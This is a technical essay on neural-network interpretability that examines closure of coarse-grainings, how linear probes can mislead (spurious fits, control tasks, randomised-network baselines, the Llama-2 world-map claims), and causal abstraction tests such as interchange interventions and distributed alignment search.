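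The main objection is that the two scores come from different experiments. In the usual procedure, described in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), the experimenter chooses each higher-level state equally often, then chooses equally among the low-level states within it. In the example, this puts the system in its eighth state half the time instead of one time in eight. If the experimenter sets the low-level states with these same frequencies, the original description also scores exactly 1 bit. In general, a coarse-graining cannot score higher when the frequencies match, because it only discards information.

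I think this objection refutes the claim of extra causal power but doesn't rule out using the measure to find a convenient level of description. Hoel now sees the reliance on effective information as one of the original theory's weaknesses, although he thinks it made causal emergence look smaller than it is.

### From training to activations

*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports exact closure in the training of a small neural network. It begins with a network whose output is the product of two weights and whose target is 2. The weights 1 and 1 give the same output as 2 and ½, but training initially raises that output at a rate of 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. The output therefore isn't closed, because its current value doesn't determine how fast it changes. The output and the sum of the squared weights together are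 closed, but that description uses as many numbers as there are weights.

They did better with a network of 240 hidden units and 720 parameters, which they trained on three inputs. They grouped the units by which inputs activated them and kept five averages for each of the three groups. These 15 numbers predicted the network's outputs throughout the run with an error of about 10⁻¹³. The result holds only while no unit changes group, and only for the three training inputs. Describing the output exactly on every possible input would generally take at least 480 numbers.

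Wang and colleagues studied how weights change during training, whereas a claim to have found a concept is about activations in a trained network. Their condition still applies if each layer counts as one step. A direction with a threshold is a coarse-graining because it sorts every activation vector into one of two groups, such as "favourable" if φ·h is above 1 and "unfavourable" otherwise. The condition holds if vectors in the same group at one layer always end up in the same group at the next.

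Let φ be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2.5, 0) both have a component of 2 along φ, so both count as favourable. They will produce the same result in the next layer if that result depends only on φ·h. If it depends instead on whether the first unit is above 1, the results will differ and the grouping isn't closed, even though a probe may have classified every review correctly. The threshold may also be too coarse even when the exact value of φ·h is enough, for instance if later layers respond differently to mild and strong praise. In a transformer, a word's next vector also depends on the vectors of other words, so a closed description will usually have to include some of those.

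The result also depends on which vectors the test covers. A grouping may be closed on every vector that ordinary text produces but fail on others, such as those that interventions can produce, just as the A and B sequence looked like coin tosses only from certain starting conditions. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) take the basic rule of causal abstraction to be a version of the closure condition that covers interventions.

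### Too many closed descriptions

Even exact closure doesn't show that a grouping is a concept. The condition always holds if every state is in one group, or if each state has its own group. Other cases are less obviously trivial. Rule 110, one of Israeli and Goldenfeld's 256 rules, can carry out any computation, but it can never produce a certain sequence of five cells. If p maps that sequence to black and every other block to white, the higher level has a perfectly reliable law that everything turns white.

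A transformer could contain something similar. Each layer adds to the shared vector, so if no layer adds anything along a certain direction, the component along it stays the same from layer to layer and is therefore closed. A probe might read some property of the input from that component. But if no layer's result depends on it, it has no effect on the output and so no meaningful causal role.

In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) address trivial cases by also requiring the higher-level description to improve on the original in a specified respect. The researcher chooses that respect, and more than one coarse-graining may be best.

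The six-state system already has this problem. There are 203 ways to sort six states into groups, and eight of them are closed. Two of the eight are the trivial ones. Three others pair each even state with an odd one:

- 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5
- 0 with 3, 2 with 5, and 4 with 1
- 0 with 5, 2 with 1, and 4 with 3

Each grouping gives three higher-level states that follow one another in a fixed cycle. The groupings fit the same law equally well but combine different low-level states, so choosing among them requires a further criterion, such as the one from the theory of natural latents.

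## What probes show, and how high dimensions produce false patterns

Researchers looking for a concept in a network usually start with a probe rather than a test of whether a grouping is closed, because a probe needs only recorded activations and a list of labels. In the best-known example, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, Meta's family of text-predicting transformers.

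### Training and scoring a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", along with their latitudes and longitudes. They ran each name through the network and recorded the activation vector at its last word or part of a word. For one layer of the smallest Llama-2, this gives a table A with a row for each place and 4,096 columns. The coordinates form another table, Y, with two columns. The probe is a table of weights, W, that turns a row of activations into a predicted latitude and longitude. Training finds the W that minimises

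‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term sums the squared prediction errors. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training examples, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A probe that sorts film reviews works similarly. It calculates w·h + b for each activation vector h and classifies the review as favourable if the result is positive.

They then tested the probe on places left out of training. Its score, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average location. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For places around the world, the probe scored 0.88 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 on the largest. For places within New York City, the scores on the same models were only 0.22 and 0.36. A more flexible probe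 with 256 hidden units raised the best world score only to 0.93. They took this small improvement as strong evidence that the information is at least linearly decodable.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Suppose someone labels film reviews by tossing a coin, then trains a linear probe to predict the labels. Cover's theorem, from 1965, says how often the probe can fit all of them. The number of ways of labelling N points in d dimensions that a linear classifier with a constant term can reproduce is

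2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The points must be in general position, which rules out special alignments such as three points on one line.

A straight line on a sheet of paper can separate three points in all eight possible ways. It can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. In d dimensions, a linear probe can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points and exactly half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. With 4,096 dimensions, that means every labelling of up to 4,097 points and half of the labellings of 8,194. The share it can fit drops abruptly around that halfway point, from about 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1.2% at 8,400.

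A probe's perfect score on 4,000 training reviews is therefore no evidence that the activations encode what the labels describe, since the probe would have scored just as well on labels assigned by coin toss. Real activations often lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, which reduces the number of randomly labeled reviews a probe can fit perfectly but doesn't eliminate the problem.

Testing the probe on held-out data solves this part of the problem. A probe that has memorised labels set by coin tosses will get about half of the new reviews right, because old tosses don't predict new ones. On 1,000 held-out reviews, chance alone rarely takes the score outside 47% to 53%. A score of 90% thus shows that the activations contain some regularity related to the labels, but not which one. If favourable reviews tend to contain the word "wonderful" in both the training and held-out data, a probe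 that detects only that word will also score well.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports a clear case of a false pattern in a published probe for whether a statement is true. Garg trained a classifier on the sequences of letters and words in statements that one number is larger than another, without using any network's activations. It classified 99% of held-out statements correctly, but got every answer wrong on statements that one number is *smaller* than another, because the wording that had appeared in true statements now appeared in false ones. The published probe, on a Llama-2 network with 13 billion weights, got 7% right in this second test, so it had evidently learned something close to the wording.

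But when the training data included both kinds of statement and the test consisted of Spanish–English translations, the text classifier got 49% right and the published probe got 97%. Testing on a different kind of statement distinguished truth from wording, which testing on more held-out statements of the same kind could not have done.

### Room for very many directions

High dimensions also provide many directions to search. The cosine of the angle between two directions φ and ψ of length 1 is their dot product, φ·ψ. For random directions in d dimensions, the cosine's typical size is 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions, so most pairs are within a degree or two of a right angle. At most 4,096 directions can all be at exact right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Among 50,000 directions drawn at random, probably no pair would have a cosine larger than 0.1.

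A network can therefore represent many more properties than it has dimensions, each along its own nearly perpendicular direction. But with so many possible directions, a researcher can easily find one that fits the data by chance. With only 100 labelled reviews, the activations' component along an arbitrary direction will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.1 with the labels. The best of 50,000 such directions will have a correlation of about 0.4, and a researcher who reported only that direction would seem to have found the network's direction for tone.

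Neuroscientists demonstrated the same problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a huge number of tests without correcting for that number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, Google's text network, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. A search of its layers for components that correlated with the tone of 300 sentences from film reviews still found a number of nominally significant results. A standard correction removes these, but some false patterns are harder to remove.

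### Control tasks and description length

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes could do this using ELMo, a text network older than BERT. Probes could sort words in its input into 45 parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Most words in the held-out text also occur in the training text, so a probe can do well on this task by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

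A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real parts of speech by a tenth of a point. The larger probe often tagged the word "Systems" in company names as a plural name, apparently because it had detected a name and a plural ending separately and combined them itself.

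High selectivity is weaker evidence that activations encode a property than Barez and colleagues take it to be. A probe that detects the word "wonderful" would also do much better on real reviews than on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a low selectivity score may also wrongly count against a probe. The random tags depend only on which word is present, and the activations may carry that information, so success on the control task may not be due to the probe alone.

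More recent controls test specific alternative explanations for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting an activation from a network's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 on one network and 0.26 on another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

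Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with description length, a measure very close to Dennett's test for a real pattern. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for 950,000 words, but only Alice has the words' tags. Sending the tags one by one takes about 5 million bits. If Alice sends a trained probe and a list of corrections instead, the message may be much shorter, but a complicated probe takes many bits to send. In another version, Alice sends the tags in growing blocks, and both train the same probe on the blocks sent so far. If the probe learns slowly, the early blocks take more bits.

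| Layer of ELMo | Tags | Accuracy | Length of probe and corrections (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | Real | 93.7% | 163 |
| 0 (word vectors) | Random | 96.3% | 267 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5% | 85 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9% | 470 |

Accuracy is misleading at layer 0. The probe does better on the random tags because each word has a single random tag but may have several real ones, and layer 0 has no information about context to distinguish them. Yet the random tags take more bits to send. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags needed hidden layers of only 55 and 35 units, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. The difference in description length shows that a simple rule links the activations to parts of speech, while linking them to random tags takes a long list of special cases.

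### Probes on untrained networks

Researchers can also keep the labels and replace the network's trained weights with random ones. If a probe does just as well on the random network, its success isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Hewitt and Liang's probes identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from a version of ELMo that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. Accuracy was 96.6% from the second layer of the fully trained network.

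Random layers do so little damage because a probe can often undo them. If a layer multiplies each vector h by a random square matrix M, a probe with weights wM⁻¹ applied to Mh makes the same prediction as a probe with weights w applied to h. Real layers also contain steps that a linear probe can't undo, but much of the information usually survives them.

Description length shows a somewhat larger difference than accuracy. In a different set of tests by Voita and Titov, describing the tags took 209 kilobits with a trained first layer and 273 with a random one, while accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. The measure is still fallible. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained second layer needed slightly more bits than the random one under one way of counting and fewer under the other.

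*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the real network and on B randomised copies of it, then calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT predicted tone much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

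BERT may still represent tone despite this result. The experiment averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence, and even random vectors let a probe tell words apart and learn which ones are favourable. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the trained word vectors tests whether the later layers added anything to them.

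### A map or a list of countries

The blog post *Spurious Sparks of AGI*, a response to Gurnee and Tegmark, argues that nobody should be surprised to find a map in Llama-2. It describes a small untrained network whose inputs included each place's country, its coordinates with a few degrees of noise, and many irrelevant random numbers. A linear probe on the hidden layer produced a rough but recognisable map.

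The post's other demonstration used a network trained to predict American economic growth from interest rates on government bonds. A probe on six of its units recovered the overall level of the rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Both examples show that structure in the input can reappear in activations without anything we should call understanding. But the map example is weak evidence about Llama-2, because Llama-2 received only the names of places, whereas the untrained network received their approximate coordinates.

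Other comparisons start from the names' word vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports one for Pythia-160m, a small open network. The trained word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 when the vectors were passed through random layers. The trained layers scored higher, so they had added some geographical information.

Garg predicted locations from short sequences of letters in the names. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used static word vectors, which summarise which words appear near a given word in a large body of text and are the same in every context. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name.

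| Basis for predicting places around the world | R² |
|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | 0.50–0.59 |
| Spelling of the name | 0.61 |
| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 |
| Smallest Llama-2 | 0.88 |
| Largest Llama-2 | 0.91 |
| The correct country and nothing else | 0.96 |

Llama-2 clearly beats spelling and static vectors for places around the world, but not for places in New York City. Spelling alone scores 0.33 there, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37, and the largest Llama-2 model scores 0.36, which is within that range. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, and the probe may have relied only on those clues.

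In the last row of the table, guessing the average location of the correct country scores higher than any of the probes, so a probe could reach an R² above 0.9 even if the network contained no map. Gurnee and Tegmark had foreseen this problem. A network might have one direction for each country, since 4,096 dimensions leave room for 200 nearly orthogonal ones. The probe could then place everything in France at latitude 46 and everything in Japan at 36 by using those numbers as its weights on the two directions, even though the network represented only which country each place is in, not where the countries are.

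To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each target place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position was. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest Llama-2, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the target's country was left out of training. The probe tended to put missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They considered this weak evidence for a map, since the network might instead have directions for larger regions.

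Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, and every probe did worse on the missing continent than guessing its average location. This is evidence against a flat map with one direction for latitude and another for longitude, but it doesn't rule out a curved map, which could also fail this test. Longitude runs in a circle, and *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that text networks represent it non-linearly.

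Llama-2's activations also contain some information about where places are within their countries, but the headline scores are a poor measure of how much. After subtracting each country's average, Barenholtz found a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and true latitude for the smallest Llama-2, compared with 0.06 for one set of static word vectors. Removing everything in the activations that a place's country could linearly predict, and training a new probe on the rest, raised the correlation to 0.55.

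Simple baselines also weaken other claims. One group reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg predicted the same attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy from the wording of the same conversations. AI systems, including a version of Llama-2, wrote those conversations while playing users with a given age or education, so the attributes were easy to tell from the text. Garg says the scores don't settle whether Llama-2 represents its users.

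### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that a layer contains information in a form the probe can decode. The layer can't contain more information about a property than the network's input does, and if the layer preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property the input determines. A linear probe is informative because it can recover only what is linearly decodable, but the network may never use the information the probe recovers.

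In the earlier network that adds apples and oranges, for example, a probe can read the difference between the two numbers perfectly from units 1 and 2. Adding 1 to the first unit and subtracting 1 from the second changes that difference by 2 but doesn't change the output, which is the sum of the two numbers.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that decoding a location doesn't show that Llama-2 uses it. They therefore looked for individual units whose weights resembled the probes' directions, and found one whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the network sentences about a famous song, film and book, each ending "was written in 19", and set the unit's activation to a range of values. Changing the value could change the predicted decade for all three works, which is evidence, though from a small sample, that the unit affects dates. To show that Llama-2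 uses a map, a similar experiment would have to replace a city's location in the activations and find that the network's answers about distances and directions changed to match.

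## Causal abstraction: testing a role by intervention

Changing one unit in Llama-2 could shift its answers about release dates, but an effect on the output doesn't show what role the unit plays. To test a role, researchers need to say beforehand what each change should do. In causal abstraction, they derive these predictions from a simple algorithm that might describe how the network works. They change one step of the algorithm, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same result.

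### A circuit that compares pairs

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for computing each variable's value, usually from other variables. Running the model means choosing the inputs and applying the rules in order. An intervention overrides one rule by setting its variable to a fixed value, and leaves the other rules unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, use a test that David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces show the same relation because the objects within each pair match. Two pairs of mismatched objects also show the same relation. People and chimpanzees succeed at this test, but pigeons have not.

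A causal model of the task has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and otherwise 0.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and otherwise 0.
- C, the answer, is 1 ("same") if B1 equals B2, and otherwise 0 ("different").

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0. Setting B1 to 0 changes C to 1, although the input is the same. In an interchange intervention, the new value has to come from another input, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), where B1 is 0 because the first two entries differ.

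Geiger and colleagues also built a small neural network for the task by hand. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore the size of the difference within the first pair, and h₃ + h₄ is the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer compares these two sums and also passes them on:

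g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)  g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
g₃ = h₁ + h₂  g₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄). An output of 0 means "same", and anything above 0 means "different". The last two weights must be negative, as they are in the formula that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives for a larger network of this design. With +0.99, two unequal pairs would produce an output of 1.98 and wrongly count as different.

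A researcher needs an alignment map to compare the network with the causal model. The map here matches B1 to units h₁ and h₂ together, and gives B1 the value 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if they aren't. It matches B2 to h₃ and h₄ in the same way, matches C to the output, and ignores the second hidden layer.

The base input is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The researcher runs the network on the base input, replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source input, and then runs the rest of the network.

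| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01, "different" | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 |
| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01, "different" | B1 = 0, B2 = 1, C = 0 |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, "same" | B1 = 0, B2 = 0, C = 1 |

The network answers "different" on each input alone but "same" after the swap, as the causal model predicts. The swap can't have worked by copying the source's answer into the base, because that answer was "different".

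### The condition and its near misses

The general condition for causal abstraction is

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level causal model. The function τ translates states of the network into values of the causal model's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the causal model. On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the causal model. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if the two sides agree for every intervention under consideration, which extends the closure condition to interventions.

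The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source for B1. The causal model predicts the output correctly in all of them. Suppose a researcher had matched B1 to h₁ alone. When the first pair in the source is (0, 1), h₁ is 0, so the swap doesn't pass on the information that the pair is unequal. This alignment gives the right output in 176 of the 256 cases, an interchange intervention accuracy of about 69%, compared with 50% when the network is left untouched.

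The network follows the algorithm exactly, and the score is only 69% because the alignment map is wrong. A researcher who saw only this score might conclude that the network roughly follows the algorithm. Any low score could result from a wrong causal model, a wrong alignment map, or both.

### Searching for the right directions

The handmade network has a separate pair of units for each variable, which trained networks rarely do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to find variables that are spread across many units. They illustrate the problem with a network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

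h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The causal model stores the first input in V1 and the second in V2, then checks whether both are 1.

Suppose the base is (0, 1), with hidden units (−0.34, 0.94), and the source is (1, 1), with hidden units (0.60, 1.28). Replacing V1 with its value from the source should change the answer to "true". But swapping in the source's h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer is still "false". Rotating both hidden vectors back by 20° turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping in the source's first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward by 20° gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the answer is "true".

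In a larger network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. The swap is

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh_base + DRh_source]

R rotates the activation space, D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, and I − D does the reverse. The search starts with an arbitrary R, performs many swaps, and compares the network's outputs with the causal model's predictions. Gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, then adjusts R to reduce the mismatch. The network's weights stay fixed.

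Geiger and colleagues trained networks on the test with two pairs, using random vectors as the objects. In the first hidden layer, the search found subspaces for B1 and B2 with up to 100% accuracy. A search through groups of unrotated units reached only 60%. These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to find the rotation, but the difference is large. By the third layer, accuracy had fallen to about 50%, which is chance level.

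They then searched the B1 subspace for a smaller subspace that stored the identity of the first object, and again got chance accuracy. The B1 subspace evidently held the relation between the objects, not the objects themselves.

The same check gave the opposite result for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The causal model had a variable for whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car"), and the search found a subspace for it with 100% accuracy. But a second search split this subspace into two parts that stored the words themselves, with 97% to 98% accuracy. The subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them, and later layers could work out the relation from the words, so even a perfect score may not show what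 a state represents.

A very wide layer can also make the search too easy. Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights that performed at chance on the task. It achieved nothing in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input. They took these results as a sign that the method can't build new behaviour from nothing. The rise in accuracy is also a reason to run the search on a randomised copy of a network before trusting a high score from a wide layer.

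*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes *Boundless* distributed alignment search, which also learns how many dimensions to assign each variable, so the researcher doesn't have to guess. The paper applied it to Alpaca, an assistant built on Meta's Llama, as it answered questions such as whether a price lies between two amounts. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang and others later found that variables located this way help predict how a network will handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

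All these searches restrict the alignment map to rotations or other linear functions. Some restriction is necessary, since Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that unrestricted maps can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task.

### Three criteria for representation

If units h₃ and h₄ play the role of B2, do they *represent* whether the second pair matches? The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, one of the authors of the paper on computational explanation, proposed three criteria in 2023 for saying that a state represents a property in a given task:

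- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong about the property.

B2 meets all three conditions. Suppose A3 and A4 stand for the expressions on two faces. B2 is 1 exactly when the expressions match, so it carries information about whether they match. The causal model uses B2 to compute its answer. If both faces are smiling but someone sets B2 to 0, B2 wrongly indicates a mismatch.

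The two units in the network meet the criteria in the same way. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), all four hidden units are 0 and the answer is "same". Setting h₃ to 1 makes h₃ and h₄ unequal, which is how the network normally registers a mismatch, and the output becomes 0.01, the wrong answer "different". The difference between apples and oranges in the earlier adding network meets the first criterion, since a probe can read it perfectly, but fails the second.

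An experimenter caused that error. It is harder to say whether a network can misrepresent something by itself. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches the circuit except on one unequal pair, which puts it into the state that normally goes with equal pairs, so it answers wrongly. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair as equal, but that depends on which causal model we use. A model with a variable that is 1 for equal pairs and also for this one would fit the network perfectly, and under it the state would be correct. Calling the state an error therefore requires preferring the simpler model, whose variable is 1 only for equal pairs, even though it fits less well. Dennett described the same choice between saying that a device makes mistakes at addition and saying that it computes some other function perfectly.

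*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion. Harding justifies it on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper objects that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation shouldn't require the possibility of error. It also objects to tying representation to a task, because this makes claims about representation less general. But interchange interventions test a state only on particular inputs and outputs, so no single experiment can establish a claim that isn't tied to a task.

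### Subspaces that work for the wrong reason

Distributed alignment search looks for a subspace where swapping the activations has the right effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a subspace can have this effect even though the network doesn't normally use it.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but is always 0.

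If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), has the same effect. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and replacing the base's component along this direction with the source's gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap transfers information that the network never uses from the first unit to the second, which is normally inactive.

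Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 usually continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second, and that certain attention parts in later layers use this information to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction carrying this information in the shared vector after layer 8 and inside the second part of layer 8, both of which come after the relevant signal appears. The second part of layer 8 has 3,072 units of its own but adds only 768 numbers to the shared vector, so at least three quarters of the dimensions there have no effect on anything later.

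For each swap, they measured how much GPT-2's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100% means the average preference is gone, and a larger fall means it has reversed.

| What the experiment swaps | Fall in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All 3,072 units inside layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
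| Direction in the shared vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the name-copying attention ignores | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole shared vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the shared vector passes every check. The direction inside layer 8 loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct preference. The search found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced this layer's weights with random numbers, so finding a direction there reveals little about what the layer learned.

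They found similar directions for facts. Swapping activations along one of these directions could make a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. This may explain why an earlier method for editing facts in a network's weights also worked in layers that didn't seem to store those facts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these are illusions. They argue that the activations produced by real inputs generally vary along some directions that don't affect later steps, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, even the third unit's direction has one, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate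 that a swap along what remains raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the check would reject the one direction that everybody accepts.

The calculation keeps the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' check swaps the full component along that vector's line, which gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same line. The check therefore can't distinguish the misleading direction from the good one in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles. In GPT-2, a similar re-description would have to mix units inside layer 8 with the shared vector.

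Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the effect is small. The direction inside layer 8 changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with accuracies of around 85% in the work on Alpaca. They regard the result as a failure to find any structure rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component among several can matter without changing the answer on its own, and that three components with this effect would be enough to change it. The objection is also weaker against the experiments on facts, where the swaps often changed the answer.

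Both sides' arguments support checking more than the final output. If swapping a direction has a large effect but swapping the whole layer that contains it has none, the direction probably does not carry the signal in normal use. The direction and the rest of the layer could in principle contain signals that usually cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every layer between two communicating parts would contain such a pair.

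### Activations the network never produces

Intervening on the halfway direction in the copying network gave the hidden vector (3, 2, 1), but inputs only produce vectors of the form (x, 0, x). According to *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), interventions often have this side effect. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The same problem arises for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, including boundless distributed alignment search, moved activations away from the natural ones.

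This matters only if later steps respond to the difference. If they depend only on whether a value is positive, for example, an unusual combination of positive values is harmless to a claim about the output. But an intervention can also produce the expected output through a part of the network that is otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues built a circuit that assigns inputs to class A if any of three units is active, and otherwise to class B:

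u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural vectors for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A common way to turn B into A is to add A's average vector minus B's, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The circuit's first two units are then 0 and its third is 0.5, so it outputs "A" because of the third unit, which no natural input activates. A researcher who checked only the output would think the added vector had worked through the circuit's normal mechanism.

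Such an intervention can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, a context signal normally has to be above 1 to produce a third answer, C. After the intervention, any value above 0.75 is enough. An experiment that kept the signal at 0.5 would never reveal this.

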